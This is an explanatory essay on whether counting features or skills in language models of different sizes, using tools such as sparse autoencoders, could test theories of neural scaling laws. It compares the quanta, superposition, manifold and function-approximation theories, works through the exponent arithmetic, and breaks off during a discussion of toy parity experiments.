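# Counting features and skills in neural networks of different sizes as a test of scaling theories

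## Features, skills, scaling laws and the tools that count them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average, over a long text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Larger models have lower loss, and loss falls regularly enough with size that developers extrapolate from small training runs to choose the size of large ones.

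Nobody has settled why the fall is so regular. Several theories explain it by proposing that a larger network holds more features or skills, or that it holds the same features with less interference between them. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have built tools that break a network's internal state into candidate features. Both lines of work use "feature" and "scale" in more than one sense.

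### The scaling law and its floor

The usual formula for loss against size is

L(N) = L_inf + C · N^(−a)

where N is the number of parameters, C is a constant and a is the exponent. L_inf is the floor, the loss that would remain at infinite size. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model could reach zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, identify the floor with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face. Whatever lies above the floor is the reducible loss.

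Taking logarithms gives log(L − L_inf) = log C − a · log N, so the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −a on log-log axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity instead of adding to it. With a = 0.35, a network ten times larger has about 45% of the smaller network's reducible loss. The straight line has been observed only over a finite range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

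The fitted exponent depends heavily on whether one subtracts the floor first. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss with no floor at all and got an exponent of 0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. They noted that the loss would have to flatten before it reached zero, but saw no sign of flattening in their data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor, a term in N and a further term for the number of training tokens. Their exponent for N was about 0.34. (They then trained a model called Chinchilla to check their predictions, and the formula goes by that name.)

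In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla data points from a published plot and found that the original fit was also flawed, because its optimiser had stopped too early. Their refit raised the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82. The exponent for N barely changed, at 0.348 with a standard error of 0.02, so this kind of fitting error cannot explain the gap from 0.076.

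Adding the irreducible loss back produces most of the gap. The table shows the slope one would measure on the total loss, calculated from the refitted constants and assuming unlimited training data.

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Apparent exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.77 | 3.59 | – |
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.61 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 | 0.08 |
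| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.98 | 0.04 |

The reducible loss falls with exponent 0.348 in every row. The total loss has no single exponent, but its slope between 100 million and 1 billion parameters is 0.08, very close to the 2020 figure.

The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies differ in more than the floor. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) point out that Kaplan and colleagues used small models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and left out embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors), which make up a large share of a small model. For loss against training compute, Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 without a floor, and the Chinchilla study reported 0.178 with one. Starting from the Chinchilla formula, Pearce and Song roughly recovered Kaplan's exponent, but only when they used small models and left out both the embeddings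 and the floor. They recommend including the floor, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the Chinchilla procedure as widely used.

Whether the floor is subtracted matters for theories that derive the exponent from something else. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the scaling law by the learning of discrete skills, and its derivation concerns the reducible loss, meaning the loss above the floor. But the exponent it reports for six models of the open Pythia family, about 0.083, is the slope of the mean loss, and the paper compares it with 0.076, which was also fitted without a floor. In the table, the mean loss has a slope near 0.08 even when the reducible loss falls four times as steeply. A theory about the reducible loss can therefore predict an exponent that matches the slope of the mean loss but not the slope of the reducible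 loss.

### Features and skills

Each layer of a network turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called an activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these vectors, such as the text being in Arabic or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often assume that a direction in the space of activations represents each feature, and that the vector extends further in that direction when the property is more strongly present. When several features are present, their contributions add up.

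A sharper definition is hard to come by. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three:

- Any function of the input. This is too generous, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat".
- Any property that humans can understand. This leaves out whatever a network has found and people have not.
- Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a single unit of the network. This was their preference, though they admit that it is slightly circular.

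The preferred definition is awkward for counting. Whether a small network has a given feature depends on what some larger network would do, and the definition gives no procedure for listing the features.

A skill is something a network can do with what it represents. Michaud and colleagues call it a quantum (plural quanta) and define it as an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or supplies some other basic ability. In their model, a network has either fully learned a skill or not learned it at all. Continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =" requires the skill of addition, while the presence of a sum in the text is a feature. A skill may use many features and share each of them with many other skills, so counting features does not necessarily count skills.

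### More features than dimensions

Counting a network's neurons or dimensions doesn't tell us how many features it has, because of superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network in superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

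Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

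This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring spokes of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers on each neighbour at cos 72°, or 0.31. It registers on the two far spokes at −0.81, but the network's nonlinearity removes that part by setting negative values to zero. If features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, and the errors add less to the loss than dropping features would. Theories of scaling differ on how far real networks overlap features in this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) distinguishes weak superposition, where only the most frequent features are represented, from strong superposition, where all of them are represented and their directions overlap.

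### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, a researcher has to find their directions without knowing how many there are. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the network under study, called the subject model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. Training the autoencoder means searching for a set of directions that makes this true across billions of vectors.

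The autoencoder has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each of its units, or latents: it multiplies x by the latent's weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's number and adds everything up, giving the reconstruction x̂. In symbols:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

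x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

cost = |x − x̂|² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active latent. The experimenter sets the penalty's weight, λ, and the dictionary size, M, which is the number of latents.

A small invented example shows the parts at work. Let the activation vector have three entries, x = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6), and let the dictionary have five latents. The first three point along the three axes. The fourth points along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the fifth along (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

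3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6)

so the fourth and fifth latents, at strengths 3 and 2, rebuild x exactly while the other three stay at zero. With λ = 0.3 this costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.50. The three axis latents could also rebuild x exactly, at strengths 1.8, 3.6 and 1.6, but that would cost 2.10. The penalty is what selects the two-latent description.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. Lowering them to 2.9 and 1.9 adds a small error but reduces the total loss to 1.47, so training leads to strengths that are slightly too low. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each vector, with k fixed in advance.

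If the dictionary in this example had a sixth latent pointing along x itself, that latent alone, at strength 4.33, would rebuild x with a loss of 1.30, which is lower than the loss of the two-part description. Whether training produces such a latent depends on how often the combination occurs in the data and how many latents are available. A latent is therefore a unit of the lowest-loss description available, and it may or may not correspond to one feature of the subject model.

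Many papers call the latents "features", which blurs the distinction between the two. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write of 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, but 34 million is the number of latents they gave the autoencoder. About 65% of those latents were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of ten million tokens, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses one symbol for the unknown features of the network and another for the entries of the learned dictionary. The hope is that every true feature has a close match among the entries, but a dictionary could meet that condition and still contain any number of extra entries.

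Sparse autoencoders also look somewhat less promising than they did at first. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen beforehand or at steering a model towards one. They still defend sparse autoencoders as a way to discover concepts that nobody had specified. Counting is closer to this second use, but it requires more accuracy, because a tool that misses some concepts or lists them twice can still be useful for discovery, but those errors make a count inaccurate.

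### Rank-frequency curves

Scaling theories concern how common features and skills are, as well as how many there are. A feature's use frequency is the share of tokens on which it is present, and a skill's is the share on which it helps prediction. A rank-frequency curve plots each frequency against its rank, from most to least common.

Word frequencies follow Zipf's law. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, so the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common. More generally, a power law has frequency proportional to 1/rank^s, which plots as a straight line of slope −s on log-log axes. Small changes in s greatly change the frequencies far down the list. At rank 1,000, an item is about 1/1,700 as frequent as the first item when s = 1.08, and about 1/11,000 as frequent when s = 1.35. When s exceeds 1 and the list is very long, the combined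 frequency of everything beyond rank n also shrinks as a power of n, which is how a power law in frequencies can lead to a power law in loss.

Rare features are hard to measure. Templeton and colleagues declared a latent dead if it did not activate in a sample of ten million tokens, but a feature present on one token in a hundred million would be missing from nine out of ten such samples. Some of the dead latents may therefore represent rare features.

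### Three things called scale

In this field, "scaling" may refer to any of three quantities. The first is the size of the subject model, which is what scaling laws are about. Hoffmann's group measures it by the number of parameters, while Liu and colleagues use the width, the number of dimensions in the activation vector. The second is the dictionary size. The third is the amount of training data, which is separate for the subject model and the autoencoder.

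Bricken and colleagues studied a single one-layer model that had 512 neurons in the layer they examined and had been trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, increasing the dictionary size 256-fold, from 512 latents to 131,072. Templeton and colleagues likewise went from about 1 million latents to 34 million on one fixed model. These experiments show how autoencoders behave as they get larger. To test a theory of why larger networks have lower loss, one has to measure what changes as the subject model grows. Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary and the subject model separately, which is closer to what such a test would need.

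If a theory specifies what larger models contain that smaller ones lack, a researcher might be able to test it by counting features or skills in a family of models that differ only in size. Depending on the theory, the count should either grow with N at a predicted rate or stay constant while the overlaps shrink. The frequencies should also fall along a line whose slope agrees with the loss curve.

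## What each theory of scaling predicts about the count

The quantization model makes the most direct prediction about a count, because in that model extra parameters buy extra skills and do nothing else. Besides all-or-nothing skills, Michaud and colleagues assume that some skills help more often than others and that networks learn the most useful ones first. A network with n skills therefore has the first n skills on a list that is the same for every network. Their last assumption is that use frequencies along this list follow a power law. With s for the slope of the rank-frequency curve, the skill at rank k helps on a share of tokens

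p_k = k^(−s) / ζ(s)

where ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) + …, which makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Now suppose that each token depends on a single skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount Δ, whichever skill it is. The reducible loss is then Δ times the share of tokens whose skill the network lacks:

L − L_inf = Δ · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ Δ · n^(−(s−1)) / ((s − 1) · ζ(s))

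The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then holds n = N/c skills, and its reducible loss falls as N^(−(s−1)), so a = s − 1 in the scaling law.

The model predicts that the number of skills grows in proportion to N and that the rank-frequency curve has slope 1 + a.

With the exponent that Michaud and colleagues report for the Pythia models, a = 0.083, ten times the parameters gives ten times the skills and cuts the reducible loss by about 17%, since 10^(−0.083) is about 0.83. The most common skill would help on 8% of tokens, and a network that had learned the first million skills would still lack the skill needed for about 30% of tokens. Halving the reducible loss would take over 4,000 times as many parameters. However, 0.083 is a slope of the total loss, not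 the reducible loss. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent for the reducible loss, 0.348, tenfold growth cuts that loss by 55%, and a million skills leave less than 1% of tokens uncovered. The predicted number of skills grows tenfold with either exponent, but the predicted frequencies of the skills differ.

The simplification that every skill removes the same amount of loss matters less, because Michaud and colleagues also worked through cases where the amounts differ, and a range of them gave exact power laws or power laws with a small logarithmic correction. For counting, the more important assumption is that every skill takes the same number of parameters, since only that assumption ties the number of skills to N.

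### The same argument for data

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived power laws from a list of items with power-law frequencies, though for data and not for parameters. His learner does nothing but memorise. It meets items at random, stores the label of each, recalls the label if the item comes up again, and makes an error whenever an item is new. If item i has frequency p_i, the expected error after D examples is

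p_1 · (1 − p_1)^D + p_2 · (1 − p_2)^D + …

since each term is the chance that the learner meets item i now and has never met it before. After D examples the learner has probably seen every item more common than about one in D. With slope s, those are roughly the first D^(1/s) items, and the combined frequency of the rest is proportional to D^(−(s−1)/s).

Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent by assuming that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The loss falls with exponent a = s − 1 in parameters and a/(1 + a) in data. The data exponent must therefore be the smaller of the two, and one can check this without examining a network's internals.

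Hutter also found that error falling as a power law in the amount of data is only weak evidence for power-law frequencies. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, his learner's error still falls as a power law, with exponent 1. Within his model, an exponent below 1 is better evidence for power-law frequencies. A power law in parameters is also stronger evidence, because if skill frequencies fell exponentially, the quantization model's reducible loss would fall exponentially with n too.

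### Dropping features or overlapping them

Liu and colleagues consider features instead of skills, and measure network size by width, m, instead of parameters. In the ideal case of weak superposition, the network keeps exactly the m most common features. Each dropped feature adds its frequency times its average squared strength to the loss. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−s), summing over the features past rank m gives a loss proportional to m^(−(s−1)), provided that s exceeds 1 and there are many more features than dimensions.

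This is the sum from the quantization model again, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as the same, but they are functions of different variables. The number of skills in the quantization model is proportional to parameters, while the number of features in weak superposition is proportional to width, which grows much more slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that the parameter count N grows with width m as m^2.52 across the Chinchilla models, so ten times the parameters means 2.5 times the width and 2.5 times the features. To produce a loss exponent of 0.348 in parameters, the quantization model needs a rank-frequency slope of 1.35, while weak superposition needs one of 1.88 (2.52 × 0.348, plus 1). Good enough measurements of the count or the slope could therefore distinguish the two theories, even though their loss curves would be identical.

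In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, the squared error on any other feature is the squared overlap between their directions. In a model of width m, the squared length of a unit-length direction is spread over m perpendicular axes, so its squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m on average. Choosing the directions carefully cannot make the overlaps much smaller. Under the bound that Liu and colleagues use, the largest overlap among 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions is at least 0.031, and the square of that is almost exactly 1/1,000. Doubling the width halves the squared overlaps, and therefore the loss.

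Under this theory, a tenfold increase in parameters adds no features. It makes the network 2.5 times wider, which cuts the squared overlaps and the loss they cause by 60%. The predicted exponent for loss against parameters is therefore 1/2.52, or 0.40. Liu and colleagues convert a Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.35 into a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06, compared with the 1 that the theory predicts.

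The 60% is close to the 55% that the refitted Chinchilla exponent gives. The quantization model gives 55% when s is set to 1.35, but it could match any other figure with a different s. Strong superposition is easier to refute because it fixes the exponent in advance for a wide range of feature frequencies.

The range ends at about m²/2 features, because no more directions than that can be equally spaced. For a width of 1,000, the limit is half a million. Features beyond it overlap more, and Liu and colleagues call them weakly represented. If these features dominate the loss, it falls with their combined frequency, as m^(−2(s−1)). In toy networks, the width exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(s − 1), so frequencies begin to matter at slopes above 1.5. This is a little odd, since in a sum of two shrinking terms, the one that shrinks more slowly should dominate at large widths. Liu and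 colleagues suggest that training picks the option with the faster decay, but they acknowledge that they have only observed this rule, not derived it.

The m²/2 limit makes feature counts hard to interpret. The total number of features stays fixed as the network grows, but the number of strongly represented ones rises roughly as m², or about sixfold for ten times the parameters, until it includes them all. If an interpretability tool detected only strongly represented features, the count could rise with network size even though the smaller networks already had every feature.

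### Capacity spread over manifolds

All the derivations so far treat a feature as a single unit, but many properties of text, such as a date, a colour or a position in a line, vary continuously. The activations for such a property may form a curve or a surface, called a manifold. A network can represent a manifold coarsely or finely, so it has to divide its capacity between representing new manifolds and refining old ones.

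Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, models natural data with percolation theory, which describes how randomly linked points join into clusters. He finds two regimes. In one, the data consist of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a subtask. In the other, a single large manifold dominates.

A simplified version of the allocation problem shows where two regimes come from. Let manifold i have frequency proportional to i^(−s). Let the network spend q_i units of capacity on it, with the error on that manifold falling as q_i^(−g). The value of g depends on the manifold's dimension, and is smaller for manifolds with more dimensions. The network minimises the total error

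p_1 · q_1^(−g) + p_2 · q_2^(−g) + …

while the q_i add up to a fixed total, which we can take to be proportional to N. At the optimum, one more unit of capacity must bring the same benefit wherever the network spends it. The benefit on manifold i is g · p_i · q_i^(−(g+1)), and setting this equal for all manifolds gives

q_i proportional to i^(−s/(1+g))

Everything then depends on whether s is smaller or larger than 1 + g.

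If s is less than 1 + g, the allocations shrink so slowly with rank that most capacity goes to the long tail. The number of manifolds covered then grows in proportion to N, and the loss exponent is s − 1, as in the quantization model. If s is greater than 1 + g, the common manifolds take most of the capacity at every size. The loss exponent is then g, which doesn't depend on the frequencies, and the number of manifolds covered grows only as N^((1+g)/s).

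For example, take s = 2 and g = 0.35. The loss falls with exponent 0.35, as in Chinchilla. But ten times the parameters covers only 4.7 times as many manifolds, and the single most common manifold takes up about 37% of the capacity however large the network gets. A researcher who saw only the loss curve could not distinguish this network from one that learns discrete skills with s = 1.35. (The same mathematics applies to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which also have to be shared out between manifolds.)

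### Scaling with nothing to count

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats the network as approximating one smooth function over one data manifold of dimension d. In Hutter's sketch of the classical argument, dividing a d-dimensional unit cube into cells of side ε and storing one value per cell takes N = (1/ε)^d parameters. If the function has bounded slope, the error within a cell is proportional to ε, and so to N^(−1/d). If its first k derivatives are bounded, better approximations can reduce the error to order N^(−k/d).

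With k = 2 and a loss that is quadratic in the error, the loss exponent is 4/d, as Sharma and Kaplan propose. A loss exponent of 0.348 would correspond to a manifold of 11 or 12 dimensions, and 0.083 to one of about 48. Hutter notes that Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension of the data in the network's second-to-last layer rather than using the number of inputs.

Under this theory, the larger network differs from the smaller one only in having finer resolution everywhere. The cells are a means of approximation, and a larger network would place them differently, so the small network's units do not recur in the large one. An autoencoder trained on such a network would still return as many latents as its dictionary size allowed. Testing the theory requires the dimension of the data, which a count of latents does not provide.

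### The predictions side by side

The table assumes a loss exponent of 0.348 for parameter count and Liu and colleagues' width conversion. The rows for Brill's regimes use the simplified allocation above.

| Theory | Units after tenfold growth in parameters | Rank-frequency slope | Do the small network's units recur in the large one? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | 10 times as many skills | 1.35 | Yes, as the most used skills | Skills that grow out of proportion to N, or common skills that the larger network lacks |
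| Weak superposition | 2.5 times as many features | 1.88 | Yes, as the most frequent features | Many more features than dimensions |
| Strong superposition | Same number, with squared overlaps 60% smaller | Any, up to about 1.5 | Yes, and the large network has no others | Features absent from the small network, or overlaps that don't shrink as 1/m |
| Brill, many manifolds | 10 times as many manifolds | 1.35 | Yes, with finer detail | Common manifolds that keep a fixed share of capacity |
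| Brill, dominant manifolds | Fewer than 10 times as many | Above 1.35 | Yes, with much finer detail | A count that grows in proportion to N |
| Function approximation | No discrete units | None | Not applicable | Loss exponents unrelated to the data's dimension |

In five of the six rows, the small network's features or skills reappear in the large one, so finding shared features would support nearly all of these theories. The quantization model and Brill's many-manifold regime predict the same count and slope, and differ only in whether a network can partly learn a unit.

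The formula a = s − 1 is also not unique to theories of features or skills. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) points out that power-law learning curves arise from memorising items with Zipf frequencies and, separately, from kernel regression. Kernel regression fits data with a fixed set of patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a strength. Liu and colleagues note that if the strengths fall with slope s, the loss in the limit of unlimited data falls with exponent s − 1, just as in weak superposition. The eigenfunctions take the place of features in the mathematics, but they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise in a text. A researcher could therefore find the predicted relation between a spectrum and a loss curve in a system with no skills.

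Strong superposition and the quantization model are also easier to combine than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues limit their theory to the loss from imperfect representation, and expect the layers to add a separate loss from processing what is represented. A network might represent every feature at every size and still gain skills as it grows. The two counts measure different things, so a constant feature count and a rising skill count would fit both theories.

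### Parameters, neurons and shape

Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that superposition, with features as directions within each layer, cannot be a complete theory of how networks represent features if features are also universal. Features are universal if two networks with equal loss on the same data have learned the same features. This conflict would affect any count of features.

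He compares two networks with the same number of parameters, which is roughly width squared times layers. Network B is twice as wide as network A and has a quarter of the layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the shape this way barely affects the loss, so A and B perform equally well. By universality, they share the same F features. But B has half as many neurons, so it must represent twice as many features per neuron.

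Katta then uses a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long sparse list from a few measurements. To recover n features from m neurons, when each feature is present on a share r of inputs, m must be at least some constant times n · r · log(1/r). He treats this bound as an equality, saying that the number of features per neuron *equals* 1/(r · log(1/r)), up to sign. If so, B's features must be rarer than A's. Since the data determine how rare a feature is, the two networks cannot have the same features after all.

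"At least" does not imply "equals" here, because the bound only sets a maximum number of features per neuron, which a network need not reach. For features present on one input in a hundred, the maximum is about 22 per neuron, times the unknown constant. For features present on one in ten thousand, it is over 1,000, times the same constant. If A holds five features per neuron and B holds ten, both could represent the same features and still be well below the maximum. B would have more interference, which would raise its loss without violating the bound.

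The division of features among layers is doubtful too. Katta gives each of A's layers an equal share of the F features, which assumes that no feature appears in more than one layer. But transformers pass most of their activation vector from each layer to the next, so a feature can persist through many layers. If every layer held all F features, B would have fewer features per neuron than A because its layers are wider, which would reverse the argument's conclusion.

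Katta's argument still holds on what he calls the core issue, which is that parameters and neurons measure different things. Parameters determine how much a network can compute, neurons determine how much room it has to represent things, and either number can change while the other stays fixed. He considers a solution in which the number of features in a layer grows with the square of its width, but thinks this would need a completely new compression scheme. The m²/2 limit in strong superposition also grows with the square of width, and it requires only ordinary superposition. If the count per layer is proportional to width squared, multiplying it by the number of layers gives a total proportional to the number of parameters, whatever the network's shape.

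Networks of different shapes allow a comparison that models differing only in size do not. Suppose two networks have the same number of parameters and the same loss, but one is wide and shallow and the other is narrow and deep. The quantization model predicts the same number of skills in both, while weak superposition predicts more features per layer in the wide one.

### Checks that use only the loss

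The quantization model can be tested without counting anything, because it predicts that if the parameter exponent is a, the data exponent is a/(1 + a). Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of Chinchilla gives a parameter exponent of 0.348, so the model predicts a data exponent of 0.26. The refit gives about 0.37, which is 0.11 higher, and the uncertainty in the parameter exponent changes the prediction by only about 0.01. The model also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, but in the refit it is larger.

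This seems to be evidence against at least the simplest form of the model, which assumes that every skill needs the same number of parameters. There is little reason to believe that assumption, and the model can fit both exponents if rarer skills need more parameters. A data exponent of 0.37 implies that s − 1 is about 0.58, and the parameter exponent of 0.35 follows if the number of parameters a skill needs grows roughly as its rank to the power 0.66. The model then passes the loss-only test, but its predictions about the count change. The number of skills grows as N^0.60, so ten times the parameters brings four times the skills instead of ten, and the predicted rank-frequency slope moves from 1.35 to 1.58. A researcher who wanted to test the quantization model by counting would first have to decide which version to test.

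A more favorable result comes from training on limited data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million unique tokens, repeating the text as many times as helped. They found that extra text helped large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies that it helps both equally, because it adds a parameter term to a data term.

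The quantization model leads one to expect this, since a network too small to hold more skills gains little from text that would teach them. Drawing on an essay by Michaud, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (2026), Xu and colleagues wrote the idea as

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

where U is the number of unique tokens, E is the floor, and A and B are constants. With unlimited text the reducible loss falls as N^(−a), and with unlimited parameters it falls as U^(−a/(1+a)). They also proposed a version called SoftQ, with one more constant to control how sharply the limit on skills switches from parameters to data.

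| Formula | Fitted constants | Typical error, all 20 runs | Typical error, predicting the 400-million-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The errors are root-mean-square differences in loss. For the last column, Xu and colleagues fitted each formula to the smaller amounts of text and used it to predict the loss at the largest. The quanta formula, which was derived from a theory, has half the error of Chinchilla's with one fewer constant, and the formulas ranked in the same order on another group's runs.

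It does, however, support a coupling between parameters and data, though skills are only one way to get such a coupling. Xu and colleagues mention a concurrent theory, Merrill and colleagues' Expressivity-Aware Scaling Laws, that leads to the same limits. Much of SoftQ's success also depends on its extra constant, and the theory of skills does not determine that constant's value.

The fitted constants also disagree with the Chinchilla ones. For infinitely large models, SoftQ gives a data exponent of 0.125, which implies a = 0.14 and a rank-frequency slope of 1.14. Its floor is 0.31, against 1.82 in the Chinchilla refit. Different text and tokens would change the floor somewhat, but a sixfold gap more likely means that 20 small runs cannot determine it. Since the exponent depends on the floor, these runs provide only a weak check on a count of skill frequencies.

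### Whether the quanta hypothesis can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the claim that error falls as a power law of compute from the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls. They argue that experiments could falsify the power law, but not the claim about abilities, because nobody can derive from it which abilities will emerge or when. The quanta hypothesis includes both kinds of claim, a power law that could turn out to be wrong and a list of skills that nobody has written down.

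In his January 2026 essay, Michaud says he knows of no clean experiment that could falsify the hypothesis. Such an experiment is hard to design because the derivation defines a skill only as an indivisible thing that lowers the loss, which gives researchers no independent way to tell whether a method has found one skill, half of one or several. If the loss on a single token falls gradually with network size, which seems to contradict all-or-nothing learning, one can reply that the token depends on many skills. If the count grows more slowly than N, rarer skills may need more parameters. If the frequencies have the wrong slope, the method may have merged some skills and split others. Each of these replies could be true, and ruling them out would require a network whose skills were known before anyone counted them.

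## Toy networks in which the right count is known

A researcher can know a network's skills in advance by inventing the task it is trained on. Michaud and colleagues did this with multitask sparse parity, a collection of small, unrelated subtasks. Each subtask asks for the parity of its own fixed set of bits, which is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. The network has to work out from examples which bits each subtask uses.

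The input consists of control bits and task bits. One control bit is on, which indicates the subtask, and the task bits are random. Suppose there are three control bits and six task bits, and the three subtasks use task bits {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {4, 6}. In the input 010 110010, the second control bit is on, so the answer is the parity of task bits 2 and 5. Both are 1, so the answer is 0. With control bits 100 and the same task bits, the answer would be the parity of task bits 1 and 4, which is 1.

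Parity fits the quantization model well because each subtask is, by construction, close to an indivisible skill. A network that uses only one of the two relevant bits can do no better than chance, since the other bit reverses the answer half the time.

Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, with three task bits per subtask. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with slope 1.4, so a = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

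The input always has 600 bits, so the parameter count, which runs from about 6,000 to 300,000, is nearly proportional to the number of neurons. The experiment therefore can't distinguish skills that grow with parameters from features that grow with width.

### Counting the subtasks a network has learned

The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, usually earlier for more common subtasks. Because these drops came at different times, the mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. Networks that were larger or trained on more data had near-zero loss on more of the 500 subtasks, as the quantization model requires.

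The results match the theory less well in detail.

| Quantity | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks learned from D examples | Proportional to D^(1/(1+a)) | Roughly as predicted |
| Loss exponent for data | a/(1+a) | Well above this for small a |
| Steps to learn a subtask of frequency p | Proportional to p^(−1) | p^(−0.81) |
| Loss exponent for training steps, a = 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Loss exponent for parameters | a | Below a when a is small, above it when a is large |

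With a = 0.4, the first row predicts that networks will learn 5.2 times as many subtasks from ten times the data. In the data experiments, the networks went through the same examples repeatedly, and Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss at the point where it was lowest on fresh examples. The networks had not yet learned some subtasks at that point, and the count agrees with the theory only if it includes those learned later. The researchers suspect that this is also why the loss exponent for data doesn't match the theory.

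The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of the error in the predicted exponent for training steps. If learning time scales as p^(−0.81), the exponent should be 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4), or 0.35, which is well short of 0.45. Much of the remaining gap could come from the task having only 500 subtasks. The theory assumes an infinite number of skills, in which case going from 10 learned skills to 100 divides the remaining loss by 2.5. With only 500 skills, the same increase divides it by about 4, because there are no rarer skills beyond those 500 to cause errors. Over that range, the loss falls with an exponent of about 0.6 in the number of skills instead of 0.4, which is more than enough to close the gap.

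The same effect should have made the parameter exponent too high, especially for small a, where the tail matters most, but Michaud and colleagues found it too low there. The number of subtasks learned may have grown more slowly than the number of parameters. They suggest that network size may affect how well training works as well as how much the network can hold. The parameter results were also noisier than the data results, perhaps because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

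### The optimiser changes the exponents

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Physics of Skill Learning* for why networks learn rare skills faster than expected. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, and performance on it began to improve rapidly just after the network had learned the common one. They call this the domino effect.

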